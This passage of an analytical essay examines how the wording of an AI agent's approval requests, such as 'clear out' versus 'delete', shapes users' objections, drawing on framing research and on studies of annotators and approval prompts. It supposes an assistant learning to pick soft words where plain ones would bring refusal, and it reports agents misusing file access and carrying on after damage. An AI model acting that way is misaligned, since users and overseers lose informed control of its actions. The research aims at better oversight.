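The averages suggest that wording did not cause every change in the ratings. The two versions of the reactor request averaged 80 and 65, which looks like a wording effect. Two versions of a request about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48 and 49, although 22% of annotators changed their ratings by more than 30 points. These changes went in both directions about equally, as they would if the annotators' answers were unstable. PluriHarms annotators never rated an identical prompt twice, so there is no baseline for how much their scores drift when the wording stays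 the same. The two software requests are also not strictly equivalent, because only one specifies that nobody will exploit the weaknesses.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran their own small survey, in which 15 people rated two such pairs. Only one pair showed a statistically significant shift. Two participants (about 13%) changed their ratings by 15 points or more. The survey included too few people and prompts to estimate how often wording changes judgments about AI.

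### Noise, inattention or missing preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' inconsistency skews ratings in one direction, so averaging over many annotators doesn't remove it. For each annotator, they compared the variation in scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the variation across randomly chosen prompts. The half of annotators whose scores varied less within themes, relative to random prompts, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. A model trained on everyone's scores would therefore learn a more permissive standard than one trained on the more consistent half's.

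They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed simulation, which repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (about 11%) when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Only the two counts together, 28 prompts, come close to 18.6%.

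The ratio itself also has a problem, because prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous. An annotator who tells them apart will give more varied scores than one who marks everything as harmful, so filtering by this measure could remove some of the most discerning people. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering would improve the trained models.

A simpler explanation is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and that these inconsistencies vary with content and phrasing. Traits such as age, education and politics also predicted almost none of the variation, so developers could not fix the problem by screening out a particular kind of annotator. Their reply is reasonable for the Kanye West question, where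 an annotator could see the chatbot's neutrality as balanced or evasive. It is less convincing for "Hello", which is about as unambiguous as an item can be, because someone who scores a greeting 10 one day and 100 another may well have been clicking through without paying attention.

They reject the objection that more flexible statistical models could absorb the noise, because each kind of inconsistency needs its own remedy. They say developers should discard or down-weight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the task where the inconsistency is a measurement artifact. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items to see who answers consistently. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

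### Where people are least likely to have an objection ready

People don't construct every preference from nothing. In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff suggested that people are more likely to have a value to report when the matter is familiar, affects them personally, and has few consequences, which they have already experienced. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) places goods on a similar scale. People buy groceries so often that they can easily price them. They have less practice buying cars and houses, and none buying clean air or the survival of a species.

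Summer Yue's inbox was near the familiar end of this scale. A request to widen an agent's permissions is often nearer the unfamiliar end, because many users have never seen what can result. Agents also ask about changes the user didn't mention. Users leave some changes out because they seem obvious, and others because they never thought of them. The view that objections are formed while the question is being answered should hold best for the changes they never thought of.

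People can care strongly about something without having a figure for how much it matters. Gregory and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged how serious deaths from 34 causes were for society by comparing each with a standard financial loss. The loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other, yet both groups gave almost the same multiples. A death caused by alcohol, for instance, was rated 0.91 times as serious as the larger loss and 0.89 times as serious as the smaller one. The groups agreed about which deaths were worse, but the dollar values implied by their answers differed by a factor of about 100. A worker may likewise know which of two folders matters more without knowing how many minutes' delay either is worth.

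### Helping people build an answer

If people form objections while answering a question, whoever writes the question helps create them. Gregory and colleagues faced this problem in contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for an environmental improvement. They concluded that survey designers should work as architects, who help people build a value they can defend, rather than as "archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there."

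Their method divides the problem into parts, because people who judge a complicated matter as a whole tend to overlook some of it. The designers first find out which aspects matter to people. People then judge each option on each aspect and say how much each aspect counts, and a formula combines the judgments.

Suppose the worker gives colleagues' access to their files a weight of 0.6 and speed 0.4. Deleting the folder scores 20 out of 100 for access and 100 for speed, so its total is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 52. Compressing other files overnight scores 100 and 30, so its total is 72. The worker can inspect these numbers and change any that look wrong, which is impossible with a bare yes. Nobody would want to do this for every folder, so the method suits decisions that are high-stakes or that will settle many later cases.

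Gregory and colleagues also want the method to exclude considerations that shouldn't count. They suspect that people would demand more compensation for a spill by a company they detest than for the same damage from a natural cause, even where the law treats blame as irrelevant to the value of what was lost. But the designer then has to decide what is irrelevant, which gives them considerable power over the answer.

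Doctors have similar power over patients. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about informed consent, where a doctor explains the options and the patient decides. If the explanation helps create the patient's preference, the doctor can't claim to be a neutral adviser. MacLean concluded that doctors should consciously accept their role in shaping preferences, avoid dominating patients and talk with them for longer than they normally do. An assistant that describes a deletion and then asks for approval is in much the same position, but it usually has only one sentence to describe the deletion.

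In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) call for a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding common faults when people construct preferences. They argue that the code must depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. In design, an assistant helping the worker reach a sound decision should mention the missing backup and the colleagues who use the folder, even if the worker wouldn't have thought of them. In prediction, an operator estimating how many workers will complain needs answers formed under the conditions in which workers will discover the loss, perhaps months later while looking for a file. Reminding workers about the backup and their colleagues when asking the question could make that forecast worse.

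## The view that wording carries information, so a changed answer can be reasonable

The assistant's choice between "clear out" and "delete" may give a worker a clue about the files. Someone who talks of clearing out a folder usually thinks it is full of junk, while someone who thinks a colleague may miss the files is more likely to say "delete". A worker who notices this has a reason to approve the "clear out" request and refuse the "delete" one. On both earlier views, workers who read either wording know the same things, because they are all told that every file will go.

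### Surveys as conversations

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners get more from a remark than its literal meaning. They assume the speaker is cooperating, and so is telling the truth, keeping to the point and giving as much information as they need. If an assistant tells a worker that some of the files have a backup, the worker will conclude that others don't, because a cooperative speaker who knew they all did would have said so.

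The psychologist Norbert Schwarz applied this idea to surveys, where respondents often can't ask what a question means, so they look for clues in everything on the page. In one experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, Germans rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the numbers ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose 5 or lower. When they ran from −5 to 5, 13% chose one of the equivalent points. Respondents apparently took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it was next to a 0, but outright failure when it was next to a −5. Sher and McKenzie, in the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, describe Schwarz's 1996 book as evidence that many supposed shortcomings of judgment come from people using this kind of unstated meaning.

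### Half full or half empty

A description can be a clue only if speakers choose descriptions in a regular way. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested this in 2003 with a 4-ounce cup filled to the 2-ounce line. *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), a blog post about the study, reports that 88% of participants called the cup half full if it had previously been empty. If it had previously been full, only 31% did, and the rest called it half empty.

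In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie explain this by saying that speakers tend to mention whatever is above its reference point, meaning its earlier or expected level. They tested this in experiments first published in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006). People rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, others the reverse, and the researchers had secretly weighted them. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of people with a mostly white die reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those with a mostly black die. The first group saw more blacks than they would have expected, and the second group saw fewer.

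Listeners also infer information from a speaker's choice of words. Sher and McKenzie gave people one full glass and one empty glass and asked them to pour water from one to the other. They then asked some people to set down "a half-full cup" and others "a half-empty cup". Those who heard "half-empty" more often chose the glass that had started full. Questionnaires afterwards showed that participants hadn't realised the researchers were testing how they understood the words.

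Speakers may be just as unaware of how context affects their wording. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, asked 200 Japanese adults the glass question. When the glass had started empty, 40% chose "half full", compared with 21% when it had started full. Most people said "half empty" in both cases, so the words were a weaker clue to the glass's starting state than in McKenzie and Nelson's study. In a second experiment, 150 people saw a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass before describing a picture of a half-filled one. "Half full" was chosen by 52% of those who had first seen the nearly empty glass and 33% of those who had seen the nearly full one. Nobody whose choice fitted this pattern mentioned the first picture as a reason.

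### What a listener can infer

Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage, because the speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions gives away something that neither description states. To see how a listener could use it, suppose an assistant finds 100 old folders. Half contain only junk and half contain something useful. The assistant writes "clear out" in some of its requests and "delete" in the rest, as follows:

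| Wording | Junk folders | Useful folders | Share that is junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear out" | 35 | 10 | 78% |
| "Delete" | 15 | 40 | 27% |

A worker who knows these habits should be much readier to approve a request to "clear out". The same reasoning works for any fact C that matters to the decision. If speakers use description A rather than B more often when C is true than when it is false, hearing A makes C more probable than hearing B does:

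if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Sher and McKenzie argue that people can reasonably draw different conclusions from two equivalent statements, because they also learn which words the speaker chose. "The assistant said 'clear out'" is not equivalent to "the assistant said 'delete'", even when both words describe the same action. This is their reply to the objection that anything that follows from one of two equivalent statements also follows from the other.

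Sher and McKenzie's argument narrows a principle that most decision theorists take for granted. The principle, which Tversky and Kahneman named description invariance in 1986, is that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same decision. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, satisfies it automatically because an option's value in the theory depends only on its outcomes and their probabilities. Sher and McKenzie would apply the principle only to descriptions that are "information equivalent", meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

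Many pairs of descriptions fail that test. In one of their experiments, people read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless and then described it to a supervisor. Both teams had the same success rate, but people were much more likely to report the brilliant team's success rate than its failure rate. Other researchers had found that people think better of a team when they read its success rate. That reaction can be reasonable, because the word "success" works as a mild recommendation. In the same way, a patient who hears a treatment's mortality rate instead of its survival rate has some reason to suspect that the mortality is unusually high.

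These results justify the direction in which people's judgments move, but they don't establish how far judgments should move or whether inference causes the shift. Giving people the missing information directly provides better evidence. Sher and McKenzie describe experiments in which people decided which of two observations better supported a hypothesis. People favoured whichever observation the hypothesis mentioned, so rewording the hypothesis in a logically equivalent way changed their answer. This makes sense if hypotheses usually mention rare things, because someone who has both a rare gene and a rare trait is better evidence of a link than one of the many people who have neither. When the experimenters used familiar examples and reminded people which events were rare, the effect of wording almost vanished.

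### "200" as "at least 200"

Sometimes the wording leaves unclear whether a number is exact or a minimum. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the certain option is described either as 200 of 600 people saved or as 400 dead. The two descriptions are equivalent only if readers take both numbers as exact, and Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that many don't. If readers take each number as a minimum, "200 people will be saved" leaves room for more survivors, while "400 people will die" leaves room for more deaths. The plan described as saving 200 is then the better one, so it is reasonable to accept it and reject the other. A worker could likewise read "I'll keep 60 of the 100 files" to mean that more might be kept, and "I'll delete 40 of the 100 files" to mean that more might be deleted.

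Mandel tested this in 2014 with a version about 600 people in a war zone. After choosing, participants explained how they had understood the number. With the usual wording, 64% read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Wording affected the choices of the "at least" group but not those of the "exactly" group. Because participants gave their reading after choosing, some may have picked the one that made their choice look reasonable. Context also changed the reading. When Mandel explained that only 200 doses of vaccine were available, 71% took "200 saved" to mean at most 200.

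### What remains when the facts are spelled out

Researchers can remove the ambiguity by adding "exactly" to the number, or by stating what happens to everyone, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 will not." If people were only filling gaps in the description, either change should lead them to answer both wordings the same way.

| Study | What made the certain option clearer | Chose it with the original text ("saved" / "die") | Chose it with the clearer text ("saved" / "die") |
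|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, 2014 | "Exactly" | 58% / 26% | 59% / 43% |
| Uri Simonsohn's classes | "Exactly" | Not tested | 63% / 25% |
| DeKay, 2026 | Both outcomes stated | 76% / 52% | 75% / 65% |

The first two rows come from *Exactly*, in which Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated Mandel's test of that word with about 98 people per group instead of about 38. They still found a strong effect of wording. Mandel's groups were so small that the 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so Mandel's result is consistent with both no effect and the full original effect. Results from their colleague Simonsohn's classes, with 250 students over two years, point the same way as the replication.

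Stating both outcomes has a larger effect. Mandel found that it cut the share of people who read the numbers as "at least" from 64% to 24%, and that wording no longer affected choices. Several earlier studies had also found no effect of wording when both outcomes were stated. But those studies were small, typically with fewer than 100 people reading the full descriptions. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 American adults on four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Full descriptions reduced the gap in choices between the two wordings from 24 points to 10. More than half of the original effect therefore seems to depend on what the usual descriptions leave out, though some of it remains when the descriptions are complete.

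DeKay attributes the remainder to tone, because "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved", even when both descriptions are complete. The remainder could also be another kind of leakage, because a full description may still hint at what the speaker recommends. Sher and McKenzie gave people both halves of the disease problem and asked them to describe the options to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. They call this evidence preliminary and don't claim that it explains the disease problem. Telling participants that a coin toss had chosen the wording could test the hint explanation, because people who were only taking a hint should then ignore the wording.

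### Valuing one outcome in two ways

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a difference in answers need not be a mistake, even when people know all the facts and expect no hints from the wording. In *Frame It Again* (2020), he claims that a person can rationally value the same thing differently under two descriptions, while knowing that they describe the same thing, because each description can bring out a real reason.

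Bermúdez uses the example of Agamemnon, the commander in Greek myth whose fleet cannot sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather obey Artemis than fail his ships and people, and would rather fail them than murder his daughter, although he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. In the chapter *Agamemnon and Climate Change*, Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical, meaning that someone prefers A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same outcome described in two ways. A worker might similarly prefer "giving the team a usable drive" to leaving the drive full, and prefer leaving it full to "destroying a colleague's records", while knowing that both phrases describe the same deletion.

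This goes beyond information leakage, since the worker learns nothing new from either phrase. It also conflicts with description invariance even in Sher and McKenzie's narrower version. Several replies appeared in 2022 alongside an article in which Bermúdez restated the case:

- *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022) argues that people who know that two descriptions refer to one outcome can't keep their preferences tied to the descriptions.
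- Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, objects that Bermúdez barely considers whether the descriptions used in experiments are equivalent at all. If they aren't, the experiments say nothing about whether framing effects are rational.
- Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, question the principle from another side. It presupposes complete preferences, meaning that a person can rank any two options or call them equally good, and they doubt that people have such preferences.

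The objection about knowledge is hard to answer once the worker has to act. Agamemnon can find both descriptions compelling, but he must either make the sacrifice or not, so he cannot act on both preferences. One can also keep description invariance by reading each preference as true only if all else is equal, such as the preference for obeying a goddess over failing one's people. Here, all else is not equal. Bermúdez's examples give the worker a good reason to consider both descriptions before answering, but they give much less support to an answer that depends on which description the assistant happened to use.

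Sher and McKenzie's point about incomplete preferences fits the evidence that people often form a view while answering. A worker who has never weighed free drive space against keeping an old archive may have no preference for the wording to distort. Either answer could then be reasonable, but the assistant would be wrong to treat a yes to deleting the archive as proof that the worker prefers the space.

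### When the speaker is an AI system

None of these experiments involved an AI system asking for approval, but the 100-folder calculation applies to any speaker whose wording varies with what they are describing. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the habit of saying "clear out" about junk. If so, a worker who takes those words as a sign of low stakes is reasoning well. But if the assistant writes "clear out" about every folder, the words carry no information, and half of the folders it describes that way contain something useful.

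The words could also mislead. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, people asked to persuade someone to take the certain option were more likely to describe the programmes in terms of lives saved. An assistant rewarded in training for getting approval could learn to use soft words mainly where plain ones would bring a refusal. Suppose it uses "clear out" for 10 of the junk folders and 35 of the useful ones, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Then only 22% of the folders it asks to clear out are junk, but a worker who still trusts the wording would expect 78%.

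*Framing provides reasons* (2022), another reply to Bermúdez, treats framing as implicit testimony that a rational listener should take into account. This testimony is useful only if the assistant chooses its words reliably. Asking it why it chose a word may not help, since Honda and colleagues' speakers couldn't name what had influenced them. An operator could instead count how often "clear out" and "delete" are each followed by a complaint or a request to restore the files. Honest wording also requires the assistant to have grounds for what its words imply. "Clear out" suggests that the assistant has checked the folder, so it is misleading if the assistant hasn't looked inside, even when everything the request states is true.

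## How far the description alone changes objections

When researchers repeated the best-known wording experiments with thousands of people, some effects shrank, some disappeared and a few held up well. Most of these experiments concern diseases, runaway trolleys and political speeches, so they give only a rough idea of how much the choice between "delete" and "clear out" would matter in a request from an AI assistant.

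### The disease problem in 36 samples

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the original disease problem to 307 students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The share choosing the programme with a certain outcome was 50 percentage points higher among students who read about lives saved than among those who read about lives lost. University staff and physicians showed the same reversal.

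Researchers often compare such results using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary within a group. For a yes/no question on which people are about evenly split, a d of 0.2 means a gap of about 10 percentage points and a d of 0.5 means about 24. The original disease problem had a d of 1.13.

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples, most of them American. They found a d of 0.60, or about 29 points, so the effect is real but about half as large as in the first experiment. It was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and never significantly reversed. It was about as strong online as in the laboratory, and in the United States as elsewhere.

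Because all thirty-six samples answered the same question, they give much weaker evidence about other questions. Monin and Oppenheimer, in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, make this criticism of the whole project, which tested most effects with a single scenario. They tested one of their own effects, about how people reason about chance, in 16 situations and found it overall but not in some of them. The evidence on the disease problem has some variety, since DeKay's experiment covered four problems. The gap in that experiment fell to 10 points when the descriptions stated every outcome. For an assistant whose request spells out what will happen to the files, 10 points is probably a better guide than the original 50.

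### How a loss can outweigh a larger gain

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. People value an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. Each further unit matters less than the one before, so the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. Losses also hurt more than equal gains please, which is called loss aversion. The 1981 article described only the shape of this value function. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published a formula with typical values estimated from people's choices about money:

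v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

Applied to the disease problem, with each outcome simply multiplied by its stated probability, the formula gives these values:

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 = 106 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 = 93 |
| Lives lost | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −439 | ⅔ × −2.25 × 600^0.88 = −418 |

The certain programme has the higher value in the first row and the lower value in the second. The curve alone causes this reversal. Loss aversion doesn't contribute, because both options in the second row are losses and the factor of 2.25 applies to both.

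Loss aversion matters when one option brings both a gain and a loss. Suppose that deleting the shared folder would save the worker's team 60 minutes of trouble with a full drive and cost it 40 minutes of recreating lost files. The assistant could describe this in two ways:

- **Starting from a drive without the folder:** "Compared with deleting the folder, keeping it would save your team 40 minutes and cost it 60." Keeping the folder is worth 40^0.88 − 2.25 × 60^0.88 = 25.7 − 82.6 = −56.9, so the worker accepts the deletion.
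- **Starting from the drive as it is:** "Compared with keeping the folder, deleting it would save your team 60 minutes and cost it 40." Deleting the folder is worth 60^0.88 − 2.25 × 40^0.88 = 36.7 − 57.8 = −21.1, so the worker objects.

Both sentences give the same facts, but the worker turns down whichever option the assistant presents as the change. With these values, the answer depends on the description whenever the time saved is between about 0.4 and 2.5 times the time lost. If deletion saved three hours and lost 40 minutes, the worker would approve it under either description.

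This calculation assumes that the worker adopts the starting point the sentence suggests, but many people would just subtract 40 from 60. Tversky and Kahneman called the theory approximate and noted that it describes some people's preferences poorly.

The 1981 article also mentions an unpublished experiment about a vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. Participants found the vaccine more attractive when told it gave complete protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than when told it worked in half of all cases. A worker might likewise approve a deletion more readily if the assistant promised complete protection against one way of losing files than if it promised to halve the overall risk.

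### Killing one or saving five

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In 1996 the psychologists Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill asked students how strongly they agreed with diverting it. Some students' statement mentioned the one person who would die, while others' statement mentioned the five who would be saved. Students agreed more strongly with diverting the trolley when the statement mentioned the people saved.

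These two statements are less closely matched than the two versions of the disease problem, because nobody could work out from "one person will die" that five others will live. The students knew both facts only because they had read the whole scenario. Requests from an assistant also often mention only one of an action's consequences. "Delete the folder, which will free up the drive" and "Delete the folder, which will remove your colleagues' files" can both be true of the same folder.

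*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive and a negative description of a moral choice, such as lives saved and lives lost. When different people read the two versions, the average effect size (d) was 0.50. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, and after a statistical correction for this, d fell to 0.22, or about 11 percentage points on an evenly split question.

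Even the corrected figure may partly reflect differences in content. McDonald and colleagues counted two descriptions as equivalent if they had the same expected value. The disease problem passes this test, although many readers take "200 saved" to mean "at least 200". They included harm to property but left out medical decisions that affected only the person deciding, so their estimate applies better to side effects on a folder that coworkers use than to side effects on a private inbox.

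They also use the result to argue that the process behind these judgments is somewhat unreliable, because if people judge an act right under one description and wrong under an equivalent one, at least one of those judgments must be mistaken. How much unreliability is tolerable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An 11-point shift may be acceptable only if the assistant can restore the folder.

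### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 the survey researcher Donald Rugg reported an experiment on whether the United States should "allow" or "forbid" public speeches against democracy. When the question used "allow", 62% of Americans said no, but only 46% said yes when it used "forbid". *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* gives the figures as 75% and 54%, apparently because it leaves out people with no opinion.

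Later studies, including one Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published in 1981, found the same asymmetry. Bregje Holleman's meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), covers all the research on these two verbs since 1940 and finds that the effect is quite large on average but varies enormously from question to question. Klein and colleagues' 2014 replication gives a d of 1.96, which would mean a gap of about 70 points. That is more than four times Rugg's, so the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

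Holleman's experiments, in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow asymmetry*, suggest that the choice between "forbid" and "allow" changes how people translate their attitudes into a yes or a no, but not the attitudes themselves. On an objection scale from 0 to 100, a person might refuse to allow any side effect they score above 50 but forbid only those they score above 70. They would then answer no to both questions about a side effect they score at 60. This finding supports the view that people hold objections before anyone asks, and it means that neither question is wrong.

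If everyone who would forbid the speeches would also refuse to allow them, about 16% of Rugg's respondents would have neither forbidden nor allowed them. An assistant that deletes a folder only with permission would treat such people as objecting, while one that goes ahead unless someone forbids it would treat them as content. The two verbs may also differ slightly in meaning, since forbidding can suggest a lasting ban while refusing permission settles only the present case.

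The word "forbid" may also affect how people weigh arguments. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments, with 655 participants in total, in which people read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Those who considered whether to forbid the thing moved further from their initial opinion than those who considered whether to allow it. In one experiment, the "forbid" group also judged the arguments on the two sides more evenly.

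### The pull towards yes

Acquiescence bias, the tendency to answer yes or agree whatever the question, makes the result depend on which answer counts as an objection. Suppose that 10% of workers always say yes and the rest are evenly divided on whether to delete a folder. If the assistant asks "May I delete the folder?", 55% say yes, so 45% appear to object. If it asks "Should I keep the folder?", 55% again say yes, so 55% appear to object. Asking half the workers each question would reveal the bias, and averaging the two results would give the correct 50%.

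Acquiescence can't explain Rugg's result, because it would have narrowed the gap. It would have added to the 46% who said yes to forbidding the speeches and reduced the 62% who said no to allowing them. If some respondents were simply agreeing, the choice of verb made a difference of more than 16 points among the rest.

An assistant that always asks "May I…?" therefore benefits every time from people's tendency to say yes. This bias can affect even the first answer, so it is separate from the habit OpenAI warns about, in which users come to approve everything after many requests.

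### A wording effect that did not last

In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir asked 170 people to imagine serving on a jury in a custody case. One parent was average in every respect, while the other had both stronger advantages and stronger drawbacks. Some were asked which parent should get custody, and 64% of them chose the second. The rest were asked which parent should be denied custody, and 55% of them also chose the second. If the wording made no difference, the two figures would add up to about 100%, since denying custody to one parent gives it to the other. Shafir concluded that people look for good points when choosing and for bad points when rejecting.

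Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,901 people in *Many Labs 2*. 45.5% awarded custody to the second parent and 47.6% denied it, a small effect in the opposite direction. After the replication, there is little reason to expect the bias that Shafir described, so it gives designers little reason to worry about the difference between "Which folder should I keep?" and "Which folder should I delete?"

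### Causing harm and letting it happen

Omission bias is a tendency to object more to harm someone causes by acting than to equal or greater harm someone allows by doing nothing. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could itself kill. Many were reluctant to vaccinate even when the vaccine would cause far fewer deaths than the disease.

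Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb disputed this finding in 2003. They argued that such experiments had not shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias. In their own study, a clear majority chose to vaccinate when the two risks were equal.

Acting and not acting are also different facts, so omission bias is not strictly a framing effect. It becomes a matter of description when the assistant can present the same event as an action or an omission. For example, if the drive will automatically remove a folder because nobody has opened it for two years, the assistant can accurately ask, "Shall I let the old folder expire?" If the assistant would have to start the removal itself, that milder wording is false, and the worker has not approved the actual deletion.

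### When people call a side effect intentional

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told 78 participants about a company chairman who learns that a new programme will raise profits and also affect the environment. The chairman doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead for the money. In one version the programme harms the environment, and 82% of participants said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. In the other version it helps the environment, and only 23% said the chairman had helped it intentionally.

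Klein and colleagues' 2018 replication, with 7,982 participants, found an even stronger effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the harm 5.34 for intentionality and the help 2.17. They also blamed the chairman for the harm (6.03 on average) much more than they praised him for the help (2.54).

Harming and helping the environment are different outcomes, so this isn't a framing effect either. But it affects what operators can learn by asking about side effects afterwards. If people judge assistants as they judge the chairman, they will call a deletion intentional when colleagues needed the files and unintentional when it happened to remove a security risk. An operator who collected reports of "intentional" side effects would then overcount harmful ones and undercount helpful ones. The comparison applies only to side effects that the assistant foresaw, as the chairman did, so it doesn't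 cover accidents like GPT-5.6's deletion of a home directory.

In the replications, changing the facts moved people's judgments further than changing the words:

| What differed | Original d | Later d | Were the facts the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease programme "saves" 200 or 400 "die" | 1.13 | 0.60 | Yes, if readers take the numbers as exact |
| Jury awards or denies custody | 0.35 | −0.13 | Yes |
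| Side effect is harmful or helpful | 1.45 | 1.75 | No |
| Someone diverts the trolley or pushes a man in front of it | 2.50 | 1.35 | No |

These are a few well-known experiments that researchers chose to repeat, so results could differ with other wordings and other facts. Still, an assistant that gets the facts right has probably avoided the larger source of error.

### Asking annotators a different question

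Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons to learn a reward function, a rule that scores an agent's behaviour. Ghafouri and colleagues studied annotators' ratings of reworded items. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues kept the items the same and changed only the question in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025).

Their participants played a simple game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid, losing points for each move and gaining them for coins and for reaching the goal. Everyone learned the scoring first and then compared pairs of short paths. Nine people answered each of three questions:

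- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The last two questions can have different correct answers. Suppose a vehicle starts ten moves from a goal worth 50 points, and each move subtracts 1 point while each coin adds 1. One path goes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. Another goes three moves towards the goal and collects no coins, for a total of −3. The first path has the better immediate outcome, but it leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the goal. If the vehicle then drives straight there, it can finish with 36 points, compared with 40 after the second path.

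The question about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift in people's answers towards the path with more points. The question about decision-making also moved answers in the intended direction, but by too little to rule out chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then learned reward functions from each set of answers. Compared with the neutral question, both specific questions more often produced a reward function that led to near-perfect play, as long as the algorithm assumed that people judged the paths on the basis the question suggested.

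A follow-up experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, with ten people for each question. Neither of the specific questions had a significant effect in the intended direction. One, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly shifted answers towards a basis it wasn't meant to encourage.

The experiment shows that people who have learned exactly the same scoring can give answers that train different reward functions, but with nine or ten people per question, it can't show how large such effects usually are. They also aren't framing effects in the strict sense, since "better immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" are different things to judge.

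The task did not involve side effects, but the distinction applies to them. Suppose an agent deletes a folder without looking inside, and nobody misses the files. An annotator rating the outcome has no reason to mark the agent down, but one rating the decision does. Developers who want agents to check before deleting should therefore be careful about asking annotators only which result was better.

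### Prompts that show a command without its effect

Many AI agents ask for approval by showing the command they are about to run. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 31 of them (about 11%), they identified uninformative approval prompts as a cause, because the prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

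In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked permission to run a long line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about that kind of command. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains.

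The problem in these 31 reports is missing information, not framing, because most users can't tell from a line of code which files will change. Someone who approves the command but would have refused a plain description of its effects is being consistent. The command and the plain description would be close to equivalent only for an expert who can read the command and knows the files it affects.

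The reports all describe something that went wrong or could have, so the 11% doesn't measure how often prompts mislead people. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether clearer prompts would have led users to refuse. Better wording also can't help when actions are approved automatically without asking the user, which was a cause in 80 of the reports.

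Agents often can't supply the missing information because they don't have it. In the incident and attack reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a file system that records what each command changes and holds the changes back until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight of them. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still see and reject them.

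## Asking before or after the change, and which answer should count

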